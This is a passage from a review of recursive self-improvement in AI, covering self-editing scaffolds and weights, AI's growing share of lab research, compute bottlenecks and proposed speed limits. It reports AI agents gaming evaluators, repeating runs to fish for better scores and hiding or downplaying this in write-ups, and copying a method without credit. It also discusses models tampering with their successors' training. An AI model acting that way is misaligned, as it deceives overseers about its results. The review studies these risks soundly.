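The first two models are the stronger ones in their families, and their scaffolds ended up about as good as professional ones written by engineers. The gain for GLM-5.3-Flash was small enough to be due to chance. The three models that improved all gained most on Terminal-Bench. Xu used newer models than Wang and colleagues and more training tasks (300 instead of 45). Either difference could explain why Xu's scaffolds carried over better.

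GPT-5.6 Luna's decline resembles STOP's results with weaker models. Xu's system may have made such a decline more likely, because it had no archive and accepted any new version that passed basic checks, even if that version solved fewer tasks. A weak model's mistakes would stay in the system until the model found and fixed them, whereas the DGM could go back to an earlier agent.

*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) tested seven models on three benchmarks and found that strong and weak models wrote scaffold changes of similar value. The models differed much more in how well they could use an improved scaffold. Weak models often did not use it. Qwen3-32B, for example, loaded the new material only 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 96 per cent for strong models. The strongest models used it reliably but had less room to improve, so mid-strength models gained most.

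*RSIFlow* (2026) suggests the opposite. It varied the model used as the improver and measured the results on a set of short programming problems. After the first round, the success rates were all between 42 and 45 per cent. By the fifth, the rate had risen by 4.9 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 11.6 with Claude Sonnet 5 and 24.4 with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol also used the most computing power, nearly two-thirds of it in the last round, which added 7.9 points.

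Some of this disagreement may come from treating the ability to improve a scaffold as one skill. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), Qwen3-Coder-Next, a large model specialised for coding, was worse at improving itself than Qwen3.6, a smaller model that coded about as well but reasoned better. The improver first had to work out why the old scaffold had failed and which general change would help. This was apparently harder than writing the new code, and a model can be a very good programmer without being good at that first step.

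## Fixed tests and fixed models as remaining limits

Hyperagents can edit its whole improver, but its evaluator and the weights of its language model stay fixed. Either could stop progress, however good the improver becomes. A test can't measure further improvement once agents score close to its maximum, and a frozen model probably limits what any scaffold around it can do.

### When a test stops telling agents apart

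Suppose that in the long run one version of an agent, A, answers 97 per cent of test questions correctly, and another version, B, answers 98 per cent. B makes a third fewer mistakes, which a user might well notice. But on a test of 100 questions, luck affects the scores more than this difference does. If the mistakes are independent, B scores higher than A only 59 per cent of the time. They tie 17 per cent of the time, and in the remaining 24 per cent A scores higher, so a system that keeps the higher scorer would pick the worse agent. For B to score higher 97.5 per cent of the time, the test would need about 1,900 questions.

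A fixed test becomes worse at distinguishing agents as their scores approach the maximum. If one agent fails once in 1,000 questions and another once in 10,000, the second is ten times as reliable, but on a 100-question test both will get every question right about 90 per cent of the time. Researchers call such a test saturated.

Saturation also makes tricks more valuable. Suppose version C would normally get 96 questions right, but it exploits a flaw in the marking program that turns two of its four failures into passes. It now averages 98 and will usually beat A, although it is the worse agent. When agents were scoring around 40, a real improvement could have added ten or twenty points, so a two-point trick would rarely have decided which version to keep. Now no real improvement can add more than three points to A's average.

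Self-improving agents have sometimes raised their scores in this way without doing the task any better. An early case was the EURISKO heuristic that gained credit for other heuristics' discoveries. More recently, models that reward their own output have learned to exploit their own judgments, as Chen and colleagues report. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by reliability, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided opinion of its own work at the bottom, and observe that self-improvement has worked best with the reliable ones. A proof checker is also hard to saturate, since someone can always supply a harder theorem, but most tasks have no comparable evaluator.

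### Replacing the judge during the search

The obvious remedy is a stricter judge as the agents improve, but scores from strict and lenient judges aren't comparable. A system that chooses its own judge might also choose a lenient one. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) try to solve both problems in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*. The name refers to a biological hypothesis that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do.

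Each version stored by the system contains task-solving agents, judges and an improver that can edit all of them. One version might include a program that writes scientific papers and another that reviews them. The search is divided into periods called epochs:

1. During an epoch, one frozen judge scores all the agents' work.
2. Meanwhile, the improver produces rival judges, and the system tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. For reviewers, these are papers that a conference accepted or rejected.
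3. At the end of the epoch, the judge with the best record on the anchor takes over. The old judge wins ties.
4. If the judge has changed, the system erases every score that depended on the old one. It scores an old agent again only if the search returns to it.

The system compares judges by a cautious estimate of their accuracy, set low enough that the true accuracy is probably higher. For example, a rival that was right on 9 of 10 examples would score 0.64, so it would not replace a current judge that was right on 80 of 100, which would score 0.73.

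Iacob and colleagues compared this with a similar search whose evaluators stayed fixed. The table gives the result for the best agent from each search.

| Task | Fixed evaluators | Changing evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Software problems (DeepSWE) | 75.0% solved | 82.1% solved |
| Programming problems (Polyglot) | 69.9% solved | 71.7% solved |
| Writing papers | 21.8% accepted | 40.5% accepted |
| Writing Olympiad proofs | 3.73 marks out of 7 | 4.33 marks out of 7 |

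The coding results are weaker than they look. The difference was 23 tasks solved against 21 on the final DeepSWE test, which had only 28 tasks, and 119 against 116 on Polyglot. Both searches also used ordinary software tests, and the changing judge was an extra code reviewer, so the benefit could have come from having a second source of feedback rather than from the judge changing.

The difference in paper writing is much larger, but no person read the papers. Four AI reviewers judged them, and their acceptance rates for the best writer's papers ranged from 5 to 86 per cent. One reviewer came from the same search as that writer. Without that reviewer, the acceptance rates are about 26 and 44 per cent, so the difference isn't due only to the writer being tuned to that reviewer. It's still hard to tell how good the papers were.

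A human-designed system scored 4.07 on proofs. If we leave out the grader that developed alongside the best prover, that prover and the human-designed system score almost the same, at 4.03 and 4.08 respectively.

The clearest evidence of saturation comes from a separate run in which the paper reviewer never changed. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers used to score the writer, so its decisions could no longer distinguish a good writer from a better one. Yet it was right about only 78 per cent of the anchor papers, compared with over 90 per cent, on fewer papers, in the runs where the reviewer could be replaced.

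### What the anchor leaves fixed

The Red Queen Gödel Machine can change its judge but not the anchor used to choose the best judge. If the system tested every judge on all N examples in the anchor, each replacement would have to get at least one more example right than the judge before it, so there could be at most N replacements, or 100 for an anchor of 100 papers. In practice, the system estimates accuracy from samples, so it occasionally replaces a judge by mistake. But the limit remains, and Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that "the anchor bounds what evaluator evolution can achieve".

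The conference decisions used as the anchor can also be wrong. Conferences sometimes reject good papers, and a reviewer with better judgment than the conference would lose marks whenever the two disagreed.

Iacob and colleagues added a second source of pressure on the reviewers. When a reviewer was replaced, the AI-written papers it had accepted went into a pool, and a quarter of each new reviewer's score depended on rejecting them. This corrected a bias towards AI-written papers, which the reviewer from the search with fixed evaluators accepted 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. The new reviewer accepted about 30 per cent of each, but it was less accurate on human papers, at 80 per cent against 88.

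The method assumes that the papers in the pool are bad, although nobody had labelled them. That assumption is reasonable while AI writers produce poor papers. If they began to write good ones, the method would favour reviewers that still rated them as bad.

Another option is to make the task harder. In the robot-training task from the Hyperagents experiments, Iacob and colleagues kept the scoring much the same but put increasingly large obstacles in the robot's path as the search went on. In the final jumping test, all five searches with obstacles produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five without. People chose the obstacles and when to add them, so the higher standard again came from outside the system.

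### Rating improvers against each other

*Escher-Loop* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) changes how a system evaluates its improvers but keeps the task's test fixed. The system has one population of programs that solve a problem and another of improvers, which are instructions for a language model to rewrite programs. The improvers also rewrite each other.

Improvers are hard to score fairly while the programs they work on are getting better. An improver that worked on the first, crude programs could raise their scores a lot, while a more skilful one might gain almost nothing later. Escher-Loop therefore gives several improvers the same programs and compares the results. The improver whose new program scores higher wins, and the system turns wins and losses into Elo ratings, as in chess. This adds almost no work, because the system has to score the new programs anyway.

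The problems were geometric. One was the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The table shows the average best score with the same computing budget.

| Method | Kissing number | Circle packing |
|---|---|---|
| One improver designed by people | 0.786 | 0.961 |
| Fifty fixed improvers | 0.568 | 0.988 |
| Evolving improvers, all rated equally | 0.811 | 0.969 |
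| Best evolved improver, then frozen | 0.925 | 0.973 |
| Full Escher-Loop | 0.963 | 0.987 |

The changing improvers and the ratings both seem to have helped on the kissing number problem, but on circle packing a varied set of fifty fixed improvers did just as well as the changing ones. Each of these alternatives had only three runs per problem.

Elo ratings have no maximum, but they can still saturate. Every win depends on the fixed formula that scores the geometry, so if all the improvers could reach the best possible arrangement, every contest would be a draw and the ratings would stop distinguishing them. The formula has the advantage of being exact, so a higher score always means a better arrangement, whereas a higher score from a paper reviewer may not mean a better paper.

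### Training a model on its own output

None of these systems change the language model's weights. Other researchers let a model help change its own weights, usually by producing its own training data. In STaR, an early method described in a survey by Liu and colleagues, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems. Developers' code then filters the attempts and trains the model on the ones it keeps. In Absolute Zero, the model also invents the problems, and a computer checks the answers by running code.

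SEAL also trains the model to write better training data. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) calls each set of data a self-edit. In the main experiment, the model reads a short passage and lists facts that follow from it.

SEAL has an inner loop, which updates the model, and an outer loop, which improves the way it writes self-edits. One round works like this:

1. The model writes five different self-edits for each of 50 passages.
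2. In the inner loop, ordinary training on each self-edit produces a temporarily updated copy of the model.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its accuracy is the reward for that self-edit.
4. In the outer loop, the original model trains on the best self-edit for each passage, which makes it more likely to write similar ones in future.

The inner update is θ′ = SFT(θ, SE), where θ is the current weights, SE is the self-edit, and SFT is supervised fine-tuning. The outer loop changes θ so that later self-edits lead to a better θ′. When the outer loop succeeds, the model therefore gets better at improving itself.

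After two rounds, Zweiger and colleagues tested the model on new passages. In one version of the test it learned one passage at a time, and in the other it learned 200 together.

| Training data | Accuracy, one passage | Accuracy, 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the untrained model's self-edits | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and data written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
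| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped. With one passage, training on the model's self-edits raised its score by 7 points over no training, even before the outer loop had improved them, and the outer loop added another 7.3 points. SEAL's model has only 7 billion weights, yet the data it generated were at least as useful to it as data from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. But most of the improvement came in the first two rounds, and further rounds added less and less.

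The other experiment used puzzles from ARC, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. Each self-edit specified how to create extra examples, such as by rotating or reflecting the given ones, and set details of the training, such as its speed. Self-edits led to a correct answer 20 per cent of the time before the outer loop and 72.5 per cent afterwards. The test had only eight puzzles, which Zweiger and colleagues had selected because a small model could solve them with the right training. SEAL still did worse than settings chosen by people, which solved all eight.

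Much of SEAL's improvement procedure also stays fixed, including the training algorithm and the questions that determine the reward. The request that prompts each self-edit was a fixed template too, though *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) lets the model write its own. The procedure is also slow, because the system must train and test a copy of the model to score each self-edit. Each score takes 30 to 45 seconds, so the 500 self-edits in two rounds would take about four to six hours if scored one at a time.

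### Forgetting earlier lessons

During SEAL's training, the system discards each updated copy after scoring it. A system that kept improving would have to keep its updates, so Zweiger and colleagues also tried applying updates one after another. The model's accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell as it learned new ones, though it didn't collapse. The training had no way to protect what the model already knew. All its knowledge is in the same weights, so a change that stores a new fact can damage an old one.

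A scaffold has much less of this problem, since an agent can add a file without changing the others. Letting the agent change the model's weights might therefore raise the limit set by a frozen model but make it harder to accumulate improvements.

More recent work tries to reduce the damage. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) rewards a model for learning new material and remembering old material, and trains it to choose which parts of itself to update. The model keeps each update, so it has already changed when it chooses the next one. *Third Eye* (2026) measures how useful an update is immediately and again after a further update. The two results can differ, and a system that always keeps the update with the best immediate score might make its next step harder.

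### Models that edit their weights directly

In SEAL, the model chooses the data, but a standard training algorithm calculates how each weight should change. In two papers from November 2026, the model instead writes a program that changes its weights directly.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, applied this to a model with 27 billion weights. The model first answers 500 mathematics problems four times each. It can then compare its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, on problems it got right and problems it got wrong. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, u, that is associated with mistakes. A typical edit to a layer's weights, W, is

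W′ = W − α·u·uᵀ·W

This reduces the part of the layer's output in direction u by a fraction α. For example, if the output is (6, 2), u is (1, 0) and α is 0.5, the new output is (3, 2). The edit is based on a guess that this part of the output contributes to the mistakes.

Eight separate sessions each propose an edit. The system tests the edits on another 500 problems that the model never sees and keeps the one with the largest gain, if any. The edited model then writes the next edits, so in this system the updated weights do become part of the improver.

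Over five rounds, accuracy on the hidden problems rose by 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0 percentage points. On a separate final test, it rose from 76.30 to 77.75 per cent. The third-round gain of 0.1 points is only two more correct answers out of 2,000. The best of eight useless edits could easily do that well by luck, so small improvements can be hard to detect even though the system is far from a perfect score. The gains also don't show that the edited models were better at writing edits. Testing that would require a parallel run in which the original model writes all the edits.

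*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain with another 27-billion-weight model. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Much of this gain probably came from the edited model less often repeating itself until it ran out of space. In one such case, the original model wrote the same sentence 549 times. The improvement is real, but the edit may mostly have let the model use abilities it already had.

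In five of the first eight sessions, the model tested its edit and then withdrew it. Smaller models in the same family did much worse. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit, and the one with 9 billion reduced its own accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero. Each session started from the original weights, so gains from one session do not yet carry over to the next.

SEAL and both of these methods still rely on questions with known answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own questions about a passage while the text is in its context. It could then learn from any document, even if no one had written a test for it. But a model that misread the passage might write a question with the wrong answer, and the outer loop would then reward it for learning the mistake.

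## AI systems that help to build their successors

The edits that models made to their own weights raised their scores by a few percentage points. Training a new model can change much more, including the architecture, the data and the training procedure. In 2026, people and AI systems did this work together.

### The steps from one model to the next

A company starts with ideas for a better model. Its staff write code to test the ideas, run experiments on smaller models, and put the changes that worked into a full training run. They then evaluate and release the new model, which can help develop the next one.

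AI can suggest many ideas, but people still make most of the decisions about which to pursue. Anthropic tested whether Claude could make some of these decisions by comparing its choice of next step with a researcher's at difficult points in real projects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's choice was at least as good as the researcher's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Researchers spend much of their day making such choices, though choosing a next step is easier than choosing a project.

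AI writes most of the code, under people's direction. It can also set up experiments, start them and analyse the results. But the experiments need chips, and they take as long to run as they would if a person had started them.

A full training run takes up a large share of a company's chips for months, so people decide when to start one. AI has begun to handle parts of post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna. After a short prompt, Sol chose the training settings, selected the chips and ran the script, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks but didn't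 mention it in the model's 81-page system card. An OpenAI employee later qualified the announcement. Running a training script is also much easier than inventing a better way to train.

AI can run and mark many of the tests of a new model, but people have to decide whether the tests measure the right things. This is getting more difficult. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. People also decide when to release the model, but this needn't delay work on its successor, since a company can use the model internally first.

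### How much of the work Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed an index of how much AI research and development is done by AI, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works entirely alone. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction, and people only supervise.

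A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how the company filled in the scale:

1. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents.
2. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how the company carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how much of the work AI did.

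By this measure, Claude led about 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at the level of collaboration or above, but Claude did none of the measured work entirely alone.

The rise since February is large, but the AL4 cut-off may exaggerate it. If much of the work was just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved a quarter of it past the cut-off. The ratings also come from Claude. The sample includes only work that left a written record, and a researcher who spends an afternoon working out why a training run failed might leave only one line in Slack.

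AI's share of the progress may differ from the 26 per cent of the work it leads, because one good decision about the training data could matter more than hundreds of routine tasks. Epoch AI has made its own list of more than sixty tasks in AI research, each with an automation rating from 0 to 5, partly so that researchers can study how much AI speeds up each task as well as how many it can do.

### Why a share of code is not a share of progress

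Anthropic's figure for code is much higher. The company put Claude's share of the code added to its codebases at about 80 per cent in May 2026. In a securities filing that the news site Infobae reported in October, it gave a figure of over 90 per cent for September. These figures don't measure how useful the code is.

The percentage doesn't show that people write less code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of that, people still wrote 1.6 times as much as before.

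Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code means for research. A simple economic model treats research output, Y, as a combination of code, q₁, and everything else, q₂:

Y = q₁^β · q₂^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If β is 1/2 and AI helps only with code, eight times the code gives 8^(1/2), or about 2.8, times the research output per person. Kwa finds that this result changes little if code and other work are somewhat easier or harder to substitute for each other than this formula assumes.

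The larger problem is that a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. In an early-2025 trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they couldn't. If we assume a factor of 1.83, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold, and output per person rises only 2.1-fold. People also ask AI for things they wouldn't have made by hand, such as a diagram of every dependency in a project, and these may be worth very little.

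Research needs computing power as well as people. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, in which the speed of progress is proportional to researcher output to the power 0.55 and computing to the power 0.45. If computing stays the same, making researchers 2.8 times as productive speeds up progress about 1.8 times, and making them 2.1 times as productive speeds it up about 1.5 times. So eight times as much code might make progress about 50% to 80% faster. These figures count only AI's help with code, and Kwa thinks the true effect on researchers could be larger.

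### An outside estimate of the speed-up

METR tried to measure progress more directly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data. They compared the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

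METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of this acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its earlier level. That is close to Kwa's result, but the agreement could be a coincidence, because both figures are very uncertain and cover different months.

The estimate depends a good deal on which models METR includes. With models from all developers, progress was only 1.4 times as fast. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Also, the index measures well-specified tasks, and AI could be improving faster at those than at research.

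Outsiders can't check the rest of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states. Anthropic itself had been more cautious in August, when it said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

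### Tests of AI working alone

METR found that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers. According to Globaia, a website that summarises the assessment, AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Two other groups tested whether AI could do a research project alone.

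*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models had to invent a new post-training method. Their results were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-designed method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access.

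GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying older methods. Its method also slowed training, and adjusting for that lowered the figure to 15 per cent. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Claude Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". GPT-5.6 Sol left the repeats out of its write-up, and Claude Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. A company using such agents would have to check every result, which would use up some of the time the agents saved.

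The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of newer models, so they mostly had to implement a known idea, but they still fell short. GPT-6 Astra did best, partially copying SDPO without acknowledging it, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. This suggests that a lack of ideas wasn't the only obstacle.

The comparison is demanding because SDPO worked well enough to publish, and we don't know how many other ideas human researchers tried and abandoned around the same time. A human team with one attempt and 3,000 chip-hours might often fail too.

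Kirgis and colleagues gave agents broader questions, the central ones from two unpublished papers, so that the agents could not look up the answers. They then asked the papers' authors to review the agents' work. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, and chips for experiments. It did all the engineering without help. The authors rejected both results, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

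The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own. But they tested these ideas on small datasets, either picked by hand or made up, and presented weak negative results as findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in nearly all the same ways.

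The researchers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample. But bias can't explain why the agents ignored the page limit or left half the money unspent, and these failures fit Epoch AI's results. AI seems to have been good at carrying out well-defined steps and poor at judging whether a project was working. That is compatible with a large speed-up at a company where people still make those judgments. Both groups tested models that have since been replaced by stronger ones, so their results may understate what AI can now do alone.

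### Whether more researchers can make up for scarce computing

If AI learned to run whole projects, a company could have the equivalent of millions of researchers, but they would all need chips for their experiments. The conditions for explosive growth in earlier sections are mostly based on the number of researchers and leave out this need for chips. Tadepalli's simulations, for example, included the computing needed to run the AI researchers but none for their experiments.

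Economists describe the problem using the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers and computing start out equally important, and a company gets 100 times as many researchers but no more chips for experiments.

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the researchers | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times as much | 2 times as much |
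| 1 | 10 times as much | No limit |
| 2 | 30 times as much | No limit |

When σ is below 1, the shortage of chips caps progress no matter how many researchers there are. When it is above 1, clever researchers can largely make up for the shortage, perhaps by designing better experiments or learning more from small ones.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how much computing OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used per employee as computing got cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. Their estimate was 2.58, which means that if wages double while the price of computing stays the same, a company will use about six times as much computing per employee.

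But models grew over the same period, so an experiment close to the size of the best current model cost more, even though each calculation got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many such experiments a company could afford, instead of its total computing, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

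The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether research needs experiments near full size. The data can't show whether it does, because there are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. That ratio came from one report about OpenAI in 2024. If the ratio changed over the years, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

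Small experiments are sometimes misleading. As Ho's figures for the Transformer showed, an invention can save much more computing in large models than in small ones, so a company that tested only small models would underrate it. AI researchers might get better at predicting how savings change with model size, which would let them make more progress with the same chips.

More recent estimates concern how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall rate of progress with the same computing. Anthropic observed a roughly fourfold productivity gain and claimed that doubling progress would take a gain about ten times as large, which implies about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this claim. The last column of the table assumes that progress rises as a fixed power of researcher speed, as in Greenblatt's formula.

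| Estimate | Researcher speed needed to double progress | Progress if researchers are 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's formula, as Kwa uses it | 3.5 times | 3.5 times as fast |
| Redwood Research | About 5 times | 2.7 times as fast |
| AI Futures Project model | About 8 times | 2.2 times as fast |
| Anthropic | About 40 times | 1.5 times as fast |

METR's result is evidence against the last row. Nobody suggests that researchers have become 40 times as fast, so if AI accounts for most of a near-doubling in progress, that gain can't have required such a speedup. The result is less informative about the other rows, or about what would happen with a fixed amount of computing, because the company's supply of chips was growing throughout. Globaia reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training computing as a cause of the acceleration, but the acceleration could still have depended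 on steady growth.

Kwa points out that computing power for AI has been tripling every year. In Greenblatt's formula, that growth alone makes progress about 1.6 times as fast after a year. So even if a shortage of chips ruled out an explosion driven by software alone, progress could still be very fast for as long as the chip supply keeps growing.

Improving a model's design cannot quickly increase the supply of hardware and power for AI. Tom's Hardware reports that two of the main makers of the fast memory that AI chips need had sold their whole output for the year. High-power electrical transformers take three to five years to arrive, and a new data centre may wait three to seven years for a grid connection.

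### Friction between the steps

Even with plenty of chips, a faster step helps only if the next step can use its output. A company that generates ideas ten times as fast but tests them at the old rate accumulates untested ideas. One reader of Kwa's analysis described something similar in product development, where AI let the team test more ideas at lower cost, but good ones turned up about as often as before.

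The steps that people still do set a limit of their own. In Tadepalli's model, AI can do a share α of research tasks, and people concentrate on the rest. Even with unlimited AI labour, research effort can then grow by a factor of at most

1/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

σ measures how well work on one task can replace work on another. If tasks can't replace each other at all, σ is 0, and automating half of them at most doubles research effort. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, automating half the tasks multiplies research effort by at most about 6, and automating nine-tenths multiplies it by at most about 370. The last few tasks to be automated therefore matter a great deal, and they are likely to be the ones that require judgment about whole projects.

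Friction could also stop progress from compounding. Suppose each improvement in a model would lead to another of the same size if nothing were lost, but each of the six steps from idea to release passes on only 90 per cent of the benefit. Some is lost, for instance, when people have to check misleading results, or when an idea that worked in a small model does less in a large one. After six steps, about 53 per cent (0.9⁶) is left. Each gain is then about half the one before, and all the gains together add up to only 2.1 times the first, much as with the self-compiling compiler.

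This result depends on how large the gains would be without friction. If each improvement would otherwise lead to one twice as large, the same losses reduce that factor from 2 to 1.06, and the gains keep growing. Friction raises the return needed for self-sustaining progress but doesn't cap progress by itself. It can also fall over time, since a model that reported its results honestly would need less checking.

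Nobody outside the companies can say how large these losses are. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that it saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, among other parts.

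## Keeping a design fixed as a safety measure

If AI progress does not slow on its own, people could slow it deliberately by keeping some part of an AI system, or of the process that produces its successors, unchanged.

### Why faster improvement could be dangerous

Ord argues that recursive self-improvement might be extremely dangerous, partly because it would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. Suppose a company releases a new model every year, and a thorough safety study takes four months. If it starts releasing models ten times as often and the study still takes four months, three newer models will be out before the researchers finish. AI could speed up safety research too, but it would be harder to hurry a company's deliberations or a government's response.

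Faster improvement could also mean larger jumps between releases. Society would then lose the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems cause before it faces much more powerful ones.

Faults can pass from one model to the next. Ord gives the example of a single unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with ours, deliberately corrupting every later AI. As with von Neumann's machines, the harm depends on where the fault is. Bad advice to one user does limited harm, but a model that tampers with its successor's training data changes the successor itself, which may then tamper with the next model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, treats this as mainly a risk inside AI companies for now, where models could interfere with their successors' training and with the evidence about whether those successors are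 safe.

Faster growth also widens the gap between the leading developer and its rivals. If ability doubles every year, a rival six months behind has about 71 per cent of the leader's ability. If ability doubles every month, the same delay leaves the rival with less than 2 per cent. Ord thinks this makes a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion. But most of these dangers would still arise, to a lesser degree, if progress were only a few times faster.

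### From monitoring to bans

The restrictions Ord lists are careful monitoring, meaningful human control, limits on how much capability may increase per month, enforced pauses at certain capability levels, and bans on some approaches to self-improvement. Laws, industry standards or a company's own rules could impose them.

Monitoring and human control allow the design to keep changing. The effect of a monthly limit on improvement depends heavily on the scale used to measure it. For example, limiting gains in a model's success rate to one percentage point a month would spread an improvement from 90 to 99 per cent over nine months but allow one from 99 to 99.9 per cent in a single month, although both cut failures tenfold. Enforced pauses need tests that reliably detect the chosen level. Bans need to define precisely what they forbid, since a ban on models that edit their own weights wouldn't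 stop a model from writing the training code for its successor.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies should slow capability gains so that risk prevention has time to keep up. He proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with access like an employee's, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI.

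Anthropic has adopted a version of the speed limit and will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time. Older models can presumably keep helping in the meantime, so the rule keeps the improver fixed for a while but doesn't stop the research.

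A waiting period sets a minimum generation time. By Ord's theorem, any such minimum rules out a singularity, however short it is. But it doesn't limit the gain in each generation. Suppose every generation doubled ability and all the other steps took no time at all:

| Waiting period | Generations per year | Growth in ability per year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | About 67 million-fold |
| 60 days | 6 | 64-fold |
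| 90 days | 4 | 16-fold |

The other steps now take months, so the effect is much smaller. If a generation takes four months, a 14-day wait makes it about 12 per cent longer and a 90-day wait 75 per cent longer. The 14-day rule therefore slows Anthropic only a little now. It would become important if AI made the rest of the process very fast, but 14 days might then be too short to learn much about a new model.

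### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. Under this policy, AI has crossed the threshold for automated AI research if either of two things is true:

- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
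- AI progress has accelerated dramatically, for reasons that probably involve the automation of AI research.

For the second, Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still more acceleration. The baselines are the fastest progress over at least three generations of models and the rate Anthropic would have expected.

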